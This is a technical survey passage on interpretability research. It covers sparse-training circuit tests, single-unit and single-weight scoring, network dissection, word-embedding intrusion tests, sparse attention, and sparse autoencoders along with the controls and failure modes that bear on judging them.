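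These tests are evidence against the pruning method, not against sparse training. They also used a harsher version of the method, which fixed switched-off nodes at zero instead of at their average. The researcher chose zero because it gave smaller circuits, but later thought that averages might have been more faithful, though using them would have meant about 100 nodes for matching a pronoun to a name. Another weakness was that pruning shrinks the residual stream, so the final normalisation magnifies the contributions of the few remaining nodes. Fixing the normalisation at its original scale made the circuits much larger and improved generalisation in only one of two models.

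Gao and colleagues had acknowledged that their circuits don't fully pass *causal scrubbing*, a stricter test that replaces each supposedly irrelevant node with its value on some other random input and swaps values that the explanation treats as equivalent. They still argued that mean ablation was unlikely to make a model look more interpretable than it is. The result on the nonsense task makes this harder to accept, although nobody has shown that mean ablation fails in the same way on the Python tasks. In the discussion of the replication, another researcher reported similar trouble with a different way of splitting up networks. The suggested remedy was to switch off random or deliberately unfavourable subsets of the nodes outside the circuit, so that a circuit can't depend on one convenient combination.

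This criticism does not affect the finding about long nested lists, because that finding concerns the complete model. The sixteenfold difference in circuit size is less certain until someone repeats the comparison with a pruning method that passes such tests.

### Explaining one weight at a time

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) removed one weight from the full, unpruned model and looked at where in ordinary text the model's predictions changed. They then used a language model to propose up to 100 short rules for when the weight matters, each written as a small program that returns true or false at every token.

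To score a rule $f$, they compared the loss of the intact model, $\mathrm{CE}_0$, with the loss $\mathrm{CE}_f$ when the weight is present only where the rule holds. With $\Delta\mathrm{CE}$ as the rise in loss from removing the weight everywhere,

$$\text{recovery} = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{CE}_f - \mathrm{CE}_0}{\Delta\mathrm{CE}}.$$

The *inverse* is recovery measured with the weight present only where the rule *doesn't* hold. For example, removing a weight might raise the loss from 2.000 to 2.010. If restoring it only where the rule holds lowers the loss to 2.001, recovery is 0.9. If restoring it only where the rule doesn't hold lowers the loss to 2.009, the inverse is 0.1. A weight counts as interpretable if recovery is at least 0.75, the inverse is at most 0.25 and the rule holds on no more than half of all tokens. The last condition excludes rules that would otherwise pass because they hold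 nearly everywhere. One weight in the Python model passed with a rule that consists of the words "import" and "from".

The table gives the share of nonzero weights that passed in four models: one from Gao and colleagues, a sparse and a dense model from the replication, and the small dense model Pythia-70m. In the last column, a weight passed only if its average score over ten new samples of text was reliably high.

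| Model | Text used to write the rule | New text | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

*The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, the study's summary for the 2026 ICML conference, uses the figures in the middle column, 17–35% against 5–9%. The stricter test lowers all the rates but widens the relative gap. The two story models are the fairest comparison because they share an architecture and training data.

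Some of the gap may reflect how much each weight affects the loss rather than how clear its role is. The sparse story model has only about 2% of its weights left, so each has a larger effect. Few weights in the dense models raised the loss by more than 0.0001, and the score is mostly noise for weights with extremely small effects. About a quarter of the sparse models' high-impact weights passed the strict test.

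Most of the rules refer to a single token or its immediate neighbour. Such rules can't express a condition like "this phrase refers to a person", so some of the weights counted as failures may have a clear but more abstract role. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim also point out that a rule describes when a weight matters, not what it computes. The rules can still refine a description of a neuron. For example, one neuron in the Python model is active mainly on numbers, and its nine input weights matter for different cases, such as numbers with one, two or three digits.

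### Do networks need selective units?

If units with a clear preference were essential to how networks work, discouraging them should reduce accuracy. The common way to test a unit's importance is to remove it from a trained network, but this can mislead in either direction. Removal may do no harm because another unit does the same job, or it may do harm only because the rest of the network had adapted to the unit. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, instead changed how selective the units became during training. They measured a unit's *class selectivity* as

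$$SI = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{\text{rest}}},$$

where $\mu_{\max}$ is its average activation for the class it responds to most and $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ its average for all other classes. A unit that averages 3 for dogs and 1 for everything else scores 0.5. They subtracted $\alpha$ times the average score from the loss, so a positive $\alpha$ rewards selectivity and a negative one penalises it.

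In ResNet18 trained on a small version of ImageNet, penalizing selectivity lowered its average from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised accuracy from 51.6% to 53.6%. Accuracy returned to its original level only when selectivity had fallen to 0.12. In ResNet20 trained on CIFAR-10, selectivity could be reduced by a factor of about 2.5 without lowering accuracy, and by a factor of about 20 with a loss of two percentage points. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy even at the smallest setting, and at the largest it reduced ResNet18's accuracy to about 25%.

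The penalty applied only to single units, so the networks might have kept the same selectivity in combinations of units. To check, Leavitt and Morcos searched each layer for the combinations with the highest selectivity. This maximum also fell, except in the last two convolutional layers, where it hardly changed, probably because the output right after them has to separate the classes.

This is good evidence that image classifiers don't need units devoted to single classes, but it bears only indirectly on sparse features. Class selectivity is different from lifetime sparsity, since most units were still active on at least 80% of inputs even when training strongly rewarded selectivity. A unit can also have a clear meaning without being selective for a class. One that detects fur responds to dozens of animals and so gets a low selectivity score, though anyone could name what it detects. Leavitt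 and Morcos cite a 2018 study by Ukita in which removing units selective for edge orientation harmed accuracy more than removing less selective ones.

### From sparse models back to dense ones

These experiments show that training can change how easily people explain a network, but not that a dense network contains the same parts in a hidden form. To look for a connection between sparse and dense networks, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside a fixed dense one, with *bridges* that translate between the two models' activations before every attention and MLP block. They trained the sparse model and the bridges to reproduce the dense model's predictions, even when a computation starts in one model and finishes in the other.

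They then changed the sparse model's coordinate for the type of quotation mark from double to single, and used the bridge to apply the change to the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. A second edit, which made a line of code ending in "return True" look like one ending in "while True", had a weaker effect in the expected direction.

The successful edit shows that the dense model has a direction that influences its choice of quotation mark, but not that it computes this direction in the same steps as the sparse model. Networks with similar outputs can divide the computation among their units in very different ways. Training also made the sparse model fit the dense one, so part of their agreement comes from the method. The results come from a four-layer dense model and two tasks, and Gao and colleagues call them preliminary.

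## Human and automated tests of individual neurons and directions

Researchers can also score the units of an ordinary dense network without training a sparse counterpart. The scores differ in who does the judging and which inputs they cover. Most cover only the inputs that activate a unit most strongly, and they usually leave out the unit's effect on the network's output.

### Matching units to labelled concepts

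Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, compared the units of image classifiers with images that carry detailed labels for more than a thousand concepts, such as objects, materials and colours. A unit in a convolutional network applies the same weights at every position in an image, so its activations form a coarse map. Bau and colleagues enlarged this map to the size of the image and kept the region $M$ where the unit was most active, using a threshold that only 0.5% of all positions exceed. They then compared $M$ with the region $L$ that carries a given label, adding up pixels over all the relevant images:

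$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{|M \cap L|}{|M \cup L|}.$$

This *intersection over union* is 1 if the regions match perfectly and 0 if they don't overlap. If each region has 1,000 pixels and they share 500, it is 500/1,500, or one third. A unit counts as a detector of its best-matching concept if this value exceeds 0.04, which would take 77 shared pixels in this example. A layer's score is the number of different concepts that its units detect.

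Because $M$ is so small, the score favours rare concepts. If $M$ covers 0.5% of the pixels compared and a concept covers 10%, the score can't exceed 0.05 even if $M$ lies entirely inside the concept. For a concept that covers 20%, the limit is 0.025, so a unit would fail even if its $M$ lay entirely inside the concept. The score also doesn't count activations below the unit's threshold. Bau and colleagues acknowledge that a unit that detects something missing from the labels gets a low score, however clear its role is.

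Human raters checked the automatic labels for units in an AlexNet trained to recognise types of place. They looked at 15 images per unit, with the most active patches highlighted. Among the units that people had found interpretable, raters accepted the automatic label for 71% in the last convolutional layer but only 37% in the first, where the list of concepts has few words for the patterns that units detect. They accepted labels written by people for 91% in the last convolutional layer and 82% in the first.

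### Rotating a layer without changing its output

An earlier study found single units no more interpretable than random combinations of units. Bau and colleagues tested this on the 256 units of AlexNet's last convolutional layer. They applied a random rotation to the activations and scored the 256 new coordinates the same way as the units. As in the residual stream, the next layer can undo the rotation, so every output stays the same.

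The rotated layer had 80% fewer concept detectors. Under partial rotations, the number fell gradually as the angle increased. A follow-up, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), also concluded that units are significantly more interpretable than expected of an arbitrary basis.

This is unusually direct evidence about axes because the information, predictions, images and scoring all stay the same. Sparse and dense networks usually also differ in their weights and accuracy. The outlier coordinates of the residual stream showed that axes can be statistically special without being meaningful, but in AlexNet the axes match human concepts better than random directions do.

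The test can't show that sparsity is the reason, because a rotation removes both sparsity and meaning. For example, units active on 1% of inputs can have an excess kurtosis of 297. If 256 such units were independent, a random direction across them would have an excess kurtosis of only about 3.5. Random directions are also a weak comparison, because a carefully chosen rotation might produce more detectors than the units do, and the next layer would work equally well with it.

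### Predicting which image activates a unit

People can judge units without a fixed list of concepts. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, showed participants nine images that activate a unit strongly and nine that activate it weakly. The participants then had to pick which of two new images activates the unit more, so guessing would be right half the time.

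The study covered 767 units from nine image models, with about 30 participants per unit. The smallest model had 6.8 million parameters and the largest 89 million, and the training sets ranged from 1 million to 400 million images. When the reference images were photographs, participants were right about 80% of the time for every model, even though larger models have more units and so less need for superposition, which might make their units easier to interpret. The newest architectures, ConvNeXt and ViT, scored slightly lower than GoogLeNet, a model almost ten years old. Synthetic images designed to activate a unit as strongly as possible helped participants less than photographs did.

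The 80% comes from the easiest version of the task, in which the two new images were among the most and least activating in all of ImageNet. For two of the models, Zimmermann and colleagues also tested images with less extreme activations, starting at the 99th percentile. Performance dropped sharply even at the 99th percentile, and with synthetic reference images it fell almost to chance. The units people understood best in the easy task were not reliably the ones they understood in the harder ones. The activations tapered off smoothly, with no separate cluster of very strong responses that might have followed a different rule. People had therefore learned much less about a unit's weaker activations than about its strongest ones.

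Zimmermann and colleagues used the same data to test whether sparsely active units are easier to interpret, as one might expect if such units respond to a very specific image feature. They found no meaningful relation between how sparsely a unit activates and its score. The scores are noisy, since 30 answers at 80% correct give a standard error of about 7 percentage points. If the true scores of units had a standard deviation of 10 points, this noise would weaken any correlation by about a fifth, which could hide a weak relation but not a strong one. The result applies to the easy task and to ordinary vision models, which were not trained to have sparse units.

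### Scoring a written description

To test units in language models, researchers often use a second language model as the judge. It reads passages that strongly activate a unit and writes a short description. A model that sees only the description then predicts the unit's activation on each token of new text, and the score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations. This method is practical for thousands of units and, unlike the image task, can cover activations of every strength.

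In practice, strong activations still dominate the result. Suppose a unit has activation 10 on mentions of the Eiffel Tower, which make up 0.1% of tokens, and activation 2 on other text about France, which makes up 1%. The description "mentions of the Eiffel Tower" does not fit ten of every eleven tokens that activate the unit. But predictions based on it have a correlation of 0.85 with the true activations, because correlation depends on squared deviations and the rare strong activations contribute most of those.

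The score also doesn't show whether the unit affects the model's output. Later layers might not use a unit that has a perfect description, or might use mainly its weak activations. Testing this requires changing the unit's activation and observing the model's output, or at least examining the unit's output weights, as the SoLU researchers did for their base64 neuron.

### Finding the word that does not belong

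Word embeddings allow a cleaner comparison between sparse and dense codes. An embedding represents each word by a list of numbers, usually a few hundred, and gives similar lists to words that occur in similar contexts. Each position in the list is called a dimension, and the standard test of a single dimension is *word intrusion*. Researchers take the words with the highest values on that dimension and add an intruder, a word with a low value there but a high value on another dimension. If people can spot the intruder, the other words must have something recognisable in common.

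In *SPINE* (2017), Subramanian, Pruthi and colleagues applied the test to two dense embeddings, GloVe and word2vec, and to sparse versions of each. Murphy, Talukdar and Mitchell had produced sparse, non-negative embeddings in 2012 by factorising a table of how often words occur together. SPINE instead starts from an existing 300-dimensional embedding and trains a network to rebuild it from 1,000 hidden units whose activations lie between 0 and 1.

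Two penalties make the hidden units sparse. One applies when a unit's average activation over all words exceeds 0.15. A unit could avoid this penalty by having activation 0.15 on every word, so the other penalty adds $a(1-a)$ for each activation $a$, which is zero only at 0 and 1. A unit can then avoid both penalties by being fully active on up to 15% of words and inactive on the rest. When the researchers used an ordinary L1 penalty instead, they got less coherent dimensions for the same reconstruction error. They point out that L1 gives the same penalty to one dimension that is active on every word as to two dimensions that are each active on half.

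Each intrusion question had five words, so guessing would be right 20% of the time. Three people answered each question, and the majority answer was used. The comparison included SPOWV, an earlier sparse coding method that also produced 1,000 dimensions.

| Starting embedding | Original, dense | SPOWV, sparse | SPINE, sparse |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 23.0% | 28.2% | 68.4% |
| word2vec | 26.1% | 41.8% | 74.8% |

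The dense dimensions scored barely above guessing. With 300 questions per entry, SPOWV's five-point advantage over GloVe could be chance, but its advantage over word2vec is too large for that. SPINE's improvements over GloVe and word2vec are both far too large to be chance. SPOWV's code is sparse too, so sparsity alone doesn't ensure a high score.

Part of SPINE's advantage over SPOWV may come from tuning. Subramanian and colleagues chose SPINE's settings to maximise an automatic measure of how coherent each dimension's top words are, and earlier work had found that this measure correlates with human judgements. They ran SPOWV with its recommended settings, which its developers had chosen for performance on a word similarity task.

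SPINE's dimensions also became easier to interpret when there were 2,000 or more of them, but performance on other tasks suffered severely. At the extreme, a code with one dimension per word would be perfectly readable but contain nothing about how words relate. At 1,000 dimensions, the effects on other tasks were mixed. For SPINE vectors built from word2vec, accuracy at classifying questions rose from 88.4% to 92.4%, while the correlation with human ratings of word similarity fell from 0.68 to 0.63.

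Word intrusion has since become the usual test for embeddings. *From communities to interpretable network and word embedding* (2024) used it to evaluate a quite different method with 4,708 dimensions, which scored about the same as SPINE. But the test checks very little of what a dimension does. If a SPINE unit is active on 15% of the 15,000 training words, the intrusion question shows only four of those 2,250 words.

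### Rotating embeddings towards non-Gaussian axes

SPINE changes the number of dimensions and loses some information. Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira (2023) avoided both problems in *Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA* by only rotating the axes, as Bau and colleagues had done. They whitened a 300-dimensional word embedding and compared its ICA axes, which are the least Gaussian, with its PCA, ZCA and varimax axes. ZCA keeps the axes as close as possible to the original ones, and varimax looks for a rotation in which each word has only a few large coordinates.

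Here a formula replaces the human judges in the intrusion test. It divides the average distance between the intruder and an axis's top five words by the average distance among those five words. A ratio of 1 means the intruder is, on average, as far from the top words as they are from one another. The table also gives accuracy on analogies such as "man is to woman as king is to what?", where an answer counts as correct if the right word is among the ten best candidates.

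| Axes | Intrusion ratio | Analogies, all 300 coordinates | Analogies, each word's 10 largest coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZCA | 1.04 | 54% | 10% |
| PCA | 1.13 | 54% | 13% |
| Varimax | 1.26 | 54% | 18% |
| ICA | 1.57 | 54% | 37% |

When all coordinates are kept, the four versions perform identically, because a rotation preserves distances and angles. With only ten coordinates per word, the ICA version keeps about two thirds of its accuracy and the PCA version about a quarter. Many ICA axes have an obvious theme. For example, the word "ferrari" has high values on an axis for cars and on one for Italian things.

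ICA's axes scored better when it ran longer, with the ratio rising from 1.42 after 100 iterations to 1.55 after 10,000. But the least Gaussian axes by one measure need not be the most interpretable. Varimax makes the products $y_j^2 y_k^2$ small. Because a rotation doesn't change $\sum_j y_j^2$ for any word, this is the same as making $\sum_j y_j^4$ large, which on whitened data maximises the average kurtosis of the axes. If varimax found its optimum, its axes had the highest average kurtosis of any rotation, yet they scored well below ICA's. A plausible explanation is that an axis can reach a very high kurtosis by pointing at a few extreme words, which count for less in the measure ICA used.

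Heavy tails can also raise the intrusion ratio by themselves. In a whitened space with 300 dimensions, two unrelated words are typically about 24.5 apart. If the top five words on an axis all have the value 15 there and are otherwise unrelated, they are still about 24.5 from one another, but an intruder with the value 0 is 28.7 away from them, a ratio of 1.17. If the top value is only 4, as expected on a Gaussian axis, the ratio is 1.01. So part of the difference between ICA and PCA may reflect the shape of the distribution rather than any meaning a person would recognise.

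Evidence from other languages doesn't have this problem. Yamagiwa and colleagues applied ICA separately to embeddings trained on different languages, then matched each English axis with the most similar axis in the other language. Translating English words with the matched axes gave the right word 19% of the time, averaged over five languages, compared with 1% for PCA. A method that learns the mapping from known translations reached 85%. The matched ICA axes mistranslate most words, but similar axes recur in embeddings trained on different text, as one would expect if they reflect something in the language rather than an accident of training.

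### Sparse attention

Many people read attention weights as a list of the inputs that influenced a decision, and a shorter list seems easier to read. The usual softmax gives every position some attention. An alternative, *sparsemax*, picks the list of non-negative numbers summing to 1 that is closest to the raw scores, and this list often contains exact zeros. For scores of 1, 0.5 and −1, softmax gives weights of 0.57, 0.35 and 0.08, while sparsemax gives 0.75, 0.25 and 0.

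*Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?* (Meister, Lazov and colleagues, 2021) tested whether the shorter list identifies the words that matter, using three text classification tasks. In the models tested, attention selects among internal vectors, one for each word, but earlier processing has already mixed information from other words into each vector. The mixing was measured by how evenly the influence on a vector is spread over the words, from 0 (a single word) to 1 (all words equally). On film reviews, the average in a recurrent network was 0.71 with softmax and 0.72 with sparsemax. In a transformer, it was 0.76 with softmax and 0.72 with sparsemax. So with either function, knowing which vector receives attention reveals little about which word mattered.

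Meister and colleagues also varied the degree of sparsity on the film reviews. As attention became sparser, its correlation with measures of each word's importance fell. They suggest that a network with sparse attention may spread its information over the internal vectors differently. However, their importance measures are not a definitive standard, and they cite a 2020 study by Treviso and Martins in which sparse attention did help to explain decisions.

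A more favourable example comes from *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025), which trained two small transformers, one ordinary and one with sparse attention, to add two-digit numbers. Both gave correct answers, but the ordinary model's attention was spread widely. The sparse model attended first to the two digits it had to add and then, in the next layer, to the carry if there was one. Tokens in a transformer exchange information only through attention, so if attention is sparse in every layer, each vector can mix in only a few others. That would remove the main obstacle Meister and colleagues found. However, the addition model is a single toy example, and nobody scored how well people understood it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, describes later work that makes a trained language model's attention sparse, but this takes further training,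 so the result is not quite the original model.

### Rare units and their strongest examples

Most of these scores begin with a fixed number of top examples, which gives rarely active units an advantage. Suppose one unit is active on 0.1% of a million inputs and another on half of them, and a researcher looks at the 20 strongest examples for each. Twenty examples are 2% of the inputs that activate the rare unit, but only 0.004% of those that activate the common one. A summary of the examples is therefore more likely to cover what the rare unit does, and the common unit may look incoherent only because nobody has looked at enough of its behaviour.

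The advantage can also be spurious. In the Eiffel Tower example, the unit is active on only 1.1% of tokens, and its top 20 examples would all be about the tower. A summary of them would seem precise and score well but miss most of the cases in which the unit is active. Elhage and colleagues' small networks contained neurons like this. Kurtosis could therefore correlate with interpretability scores even if high-kurtosis units were no more monosemantic than others, because fewer inputs determine their scores.

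The rotation experiment partly avoids the problem by keeping the same 0.5% of positions for every direction. For other scores, a fairer comparison would match units by how often they are active and choose test inputs from the whole range of nonzero activations. Choosing by percentile over *all* inputs would not work, because a ReLU unit that outputs zero on 97% of images also outputs zero on the image at its 95th percentile. The test should then count two kinds of error separately: inputs that fit the description but don't activate the unit, and inputs that activate the unit but don't fit the description. The Eiffel Tower description would make no errors of the first kind but would miss 91% of the active tokens.

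Those misses matter if the weak activations affect the model's predictions. To test this, a researcher could set the unit to zero only on the inputs that the description misses and measure how much the loss rises, much as Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim did for single weights. If the loss barely changes, the short description is good enough to explain the model's behaviour on that text. If it rises substantially, the unit has a further role that its strongest examples don't show.

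## Sparse autoencoders and the controls they need

The neurons and principal components of a dense network don't have to line up with its features, so testing individual directions requires another way to find good ones. One method is to train a separate network, called a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), on the activations of a finished model. Each of the SAE's hidden units, called *latents*, has a direction in the model's activation space, and the SAE rebuilds every activation vector as a sum of a few of these directions. SAEs can produce thousands of latents with clear descriptions even when they are trained on networks that have learned nothing.

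### What the penalty adds to reconstruction

Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, used a simple version. For an activation vector $x$, their SAE computes

$$c = \mathrm{ReLU}(Mx + b), \qquad \hat{x} = \sum_i c_i f_i,$$

where $f_i$ is row $i$ of the matrix $M$ and has length 1. Training minimises

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \alpha \sum_i c_i.$$

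The first term measures the reconstruction error, and the second is an L1 penalty on the latents' activations. The directions have a fixed length because training could otherwise lower the penalty by making the directions longer and the activations smaller. Many later SAEs use separate matrices for encoding and decoding, and some replace the L1 penalty. *TopK* SAEs keep the $k$ largest latents on each input, *BatchTopK* SAEs apply the limit to a whole batch of inputs at once, and *JumpReLU* SAEs set every value below a threshold to zero.

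Reconstruction alone can't determine the directions. Suppose two features have perpendicular directions, and each is present independently with probability $p$, always at strength 1. One dictionary uses the two feature directions. Another is rotated by 45 degrees, with one direction along the features' sum and two opposite directions along their difference, because latents can't be negative. Both dictionaries reconstruct every vector perfectly, but their penalties differ.

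| Features present | Total activity, feature directions | Total activity, rotated directions |
|---|---|---|
| One | 1 | 1.41 |
| Both | 2 | 1.41 |

Averaged over inputs, the penalty is lower for the true feature directions only when features are rare enough, with $p$ below $2-\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.59. When features are more common than that, the penalty selects the wrong directions.

An SAE with a third latent can keep the two feature directions and use the third latent for their combination, switching the other two off when both features are present. This lowers the total activity on those inputs from 2 to 1.41 for any value of $p$. The L1 objective therefore favors a latent for the combination even when the features are independent, although at $p = 0.05$ this latent reduces the average penalty by only 1.5%.

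Better reconstruction can make a description harder to interpret. In *SplInterp*, Budd, Ideami and colleagues (2025) point out that an SAE is a linear map plus a constant while the same latents stay active. They prove that the most accurate autoencoder built from such pieces would divide the activation space into regions and apply a separate PCA in each, so its first coordinate in one region would be unrelated to its first coordinate in another. An SAE reconstructs less accurately, but each latent keeps the same direction in every region.

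### Conditions for recovering the true features

Klindt and colleagues set out the theoretical case for SAEs in two steps. First, according to identifiability theory, a network trained as a classifier represents a linear mixture of the variables behind its data. Second, sparse coding can recover those variables from the mixture, though not their order. The first step assumes that the map from the variables to the network's activations is invertible, that the task depends on every variable, and that training reaches the best possible solution. A large model is unlikely to meet all three assumptions exactly.

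The second step requires sparse activity and directions that aren't too similar. Let $\mu$ be the largest cosine, ignoring signs, between any two feature directions, and suppose that at most $K$ features are active at once. Two different combinations can give the same activation vector only if some set of $2K$ directions is linearly dependent, which requires $(2K-1)\mu \geq 1$. The sparsest description is therefore unique whenever

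$$K < \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{1}{\mu}\right).$$

With $\mu = 0.1$ this guarantees uniqueness for up to five active features, and with $\mu = 0.5$ for only one. This is a worst-case bound, and the compressed-sensing result described earlier allows many more active features for typical random directions. However, an SAE also has to learn the directions.

An SAE can explain most of the variance in its input while recovering almost none of the features that generated it. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated 100-dimensional vectors from 3,200 random feature directions, with an average of 20 features active at a time. They gave four types of SAE the correct number of latents and the correct average number of active ones. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. The other three types recovered almost none,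 although they explained about 67% of the variance. BatchTopK, for example, matched only three of the 3,200 directions with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8.

In a second version, some features were thousands of times more common than others. All four SAE types explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features while the others recovered 7–9%, almost all of them among the most common. An SAE can therefore reconstruct activations fairly well without finding most of the features that produced them.

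With these numbers, $K\log(N/K)$ is about 101, slightly more than the 100 dimensions available, so recovery is at the edge of what the theory allows even when the directions are known. But TopK succeeded in the first version, so the data contained enough information to find the directions, and the other types failed for a different reason.

### The comparison with neurons, PCA and ICA

Cunningham and colleagues had no list of true features for their language models, so they compared methods by how well the resulting directions could be described. They trained SAEs on the residual streams of small Pythia models and compared 150 latents with 150 coordinates, random directions, PCA axes and ICA axes. A language model described each direction, and they scored the descriptions with the correlation measure explained earlier.

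SAE latents scored far higher on average in the early layers. Their lead shrank with depth. ICA did about as well in layer 4, and the SAE had hardly any advantage in the final layer. The scores were modest in absolute terms. The first five latents in layer 1 had the following results.

| Description | Score |
|---|---|
| The number 5, with weaker responses to names and some nouns | 0.57 |
| The letter W and words beginning with it | 0.55 |
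| Parts of names, especially last names | 0.33 |
| Legal terms and references to court cases | 0.19 |
| Actions performed by a subject or object | −0.11 |

The comparison somewhat favours the SAE. Cunningham and colleagues ran ICA on only about 4 million activations because it converges slowly. They also set the negative values of coordinates and random directions to zero, which leaves a typical random direction active on about half of all tokens. SAE latents are active much less often, and rarely active units have an advantage in such scores.

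A second experiment, which needed no descriptions, had the model complete sentences such as "Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to". The researchers replaced "Bob" with "Vanessa", recorded the latents' activations, and copied some of them into the model while it processed the original sentence. They had to copy fewer SAE latents than PCA components to bring the model's predictions equally close to those for the changed sentence. An autoencoder trained without the sparsity penalty lacked this advantage, which is good evidence that the penalty, and not just the extra training, helped to separate the information relevant to this task.

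Klindt and colleagues report that in their earlier work on image networks, chosen combinations of units were on average more interpretable than single units. This is compatible with Bau and colleagues' rotation experiment, because that experiment compared units only with *random* combinations.

### Linear probes and the word "short"

More recent comparisons use a stronger baseline called a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that learns the direction for one concept from labelled examples. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) trained one probe for each letter of the alphabet on the residual stream of the language model Gemma-2-2B. Each probe was trained to detect tokens that begin with its letter. They compared each probe with the most similar latent from Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs from Google DeepMind.

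No SAE performed as well as the probes. In SAEs with few active latents per token, the letter latents were usually right when active but missed many words. They caught more words in SAEs with many active latents, but also responded to wrong ones. Budd and colleagues cite a 2025 report in which Google DeepMind's interpretability team also found SAEs worse than linear probes on a practical task. The team no longer expected SAEs to transform the field, though it didn't consider them useless.

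A probe has the advantage of labels, whereas an SAE has to find the concept without being told about it. But Chanin and colleagues also found a reason for the missed words that lies in the SAE's objective. Let $s$ be the direction for "starts with S" and $t$ the direction for the word "short", perpendicular and both of length 1. Whenever $t$ is present, $s$ is present too, so the activation vector for "short" contains $s + t$. An SAE can represent it in two ways:

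- One latent for $s$ and one for $t$, both with activation 1. Two latents are active and the L1 penalty is proportional to 2.
- A single latent with direction $(s+t)/\sqrt{2}$ and activation 1.41. One latent is active and the penalty is proportional to 1.41.

Both give a perfect reconstruction, so training favours the second, which has the lower penalty. The latent for "starts with S" then has to stay off on "short", so it detects "starts with S, unless the word is 'short'". Chanin and colleagues call this *feature absorption*. They reproduced it in an SAE with four latents trained on four perpendicular features. When the features were independent, the SAE recovered all four. When one feature occurred only with another, the latent for the rarer feature absorbed the direction of the more common one.

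The same thing happened in Gemma-2-2B. One latent in layer 3 seemed to detect words starting with S, but it did not activate on "short", while a latent specific to that word did. The "short" latent's similarity to the S probe was only 0.12, about a fifth of the S latent's, but its activation was about five times the S latent's typical value, so it added a similar amount of the S direction. Removing the "short" latent greatly weakened the model's preference for S as the word's first letter, but removing only the part of it outside the S direction had no significant effect.

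The model therefore did use the S direction on "short", and only the SAE's description omitted it. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in all of the several hundred language-model SAEs they tested, and changing the size or sparsity did not eliminate it. This is a problem for using a latent as a monitor, because the latent's strongest examples don't show which cases it will miss.

*Feature splitting* is less harmful because each of the resulting latents can still have an accurate description. One SAE had separate latents for words starting with a capital L and a small l, and Cunningham and colleagues found three latents that respond to apostrophes in different contexts. But whether "starts with L" is one feature or two depends on how many latents the SAE has.

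### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs with some parts fixed at random values to find out which scores depend on the directions an SAE learns. Their main experiments used SAEs with 73,728 latents on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. In one control, they gave the latents fixed random directions and trained only the encoder, which determines when each latent is active. In another, they gave the encoder fixed random weights and trained only the thresholds and the latents' directions.

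| Measure | Fully trained | Random directions | Random encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained (JumpReLU) | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Accuracy of the best latent at detecting a concept (BatchTopK) | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Causal editing (BatchTopK) | 0.72–0.74 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.63 |

Guessing would give 0.5 in the second row. The third row measures whether swapping latents can change one fact, such as the country Paris is in, without changing others, such as the language people speak there.

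The second measure fails the check most clearly. The researchers suggest that some of the tens of thousands of latents will match a concept by chance, so picking the best one gives a good score even when no directions were learned. Reconstruction and editing do distinguish the trained SAEs from these two controls, though the controls still score well above what one might expect from random parts.

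The paper's headline result is closer to a tie, but it comes mostly from a third control. In this control, each direction could move as long as it kept a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start. The control explained 79% of the variance and matched or exceeded the fully trained SAE on editing. Using its feature descriptions, a language model could tell active from inactive text with an accuracy of 0.88, compared with 0.90 for the fully trained SAE.

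These directions aren't fully random, though. Since $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$, a direction can keep a cosine of 0.8 with its starting direction and still have a cosine of 0.6 with any feature perpendicular to that starting direction, whereas two unrelated directions in this model's 2,304-dimensional space typically have a cosine of about 0.02. The control therefore shows that SAEs can score well with partly learned directions, which is a weaker finding than if they scored well with random ones. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of current evaluation methods, not as a verdict on SAEs.

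### SAEs trained on random networks

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) randomised the language model instead of the SAE, using Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In some copies they replaced all the weights with Gaussian noise of the same mean and variance. In others they replaced all the weights except the trained token embeddings, or used the weights from before training. They trained SAEs on each copy, then had a language model describe 100 latents per SAE and judge from each description whether marked tokens activated the latent.

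The scores for trained and random networks overlapped in the largest model, but the trained network scored higher in the smallest model. Scores were near chance only in a control that gave every token a new random vector each time it appeared.

Sparsity in the input may explain the result of this control. A language model's input is already extremely sparse, since each position contains one token out of tens of thousands. Write the vector at a position as $Dz$, where $z$ marks which token is present and the columns of $D$ are the tokens' directions. Multiplying by a random matrix $W$ gives $W(Dz) = (WD)z$, which changes the directions but keeps the same sparse $z$. This argument doesn't cover the nonlinear layers of a random network, but in small experiments Heap and colleagues found that such layers preserved the sparse structure and perhaps strengthened it. An SAE can then find a latent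 for a single token, and a description such as "the word 'nature'" is easy to write and check.

Trained and random networks did differ in what their latents detected. Heap and colleagues measured how widely a latent's activation was spread over different tokens. The spread increased with depth in trained models, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract properties. It was lower in random models and did not increase in this way.

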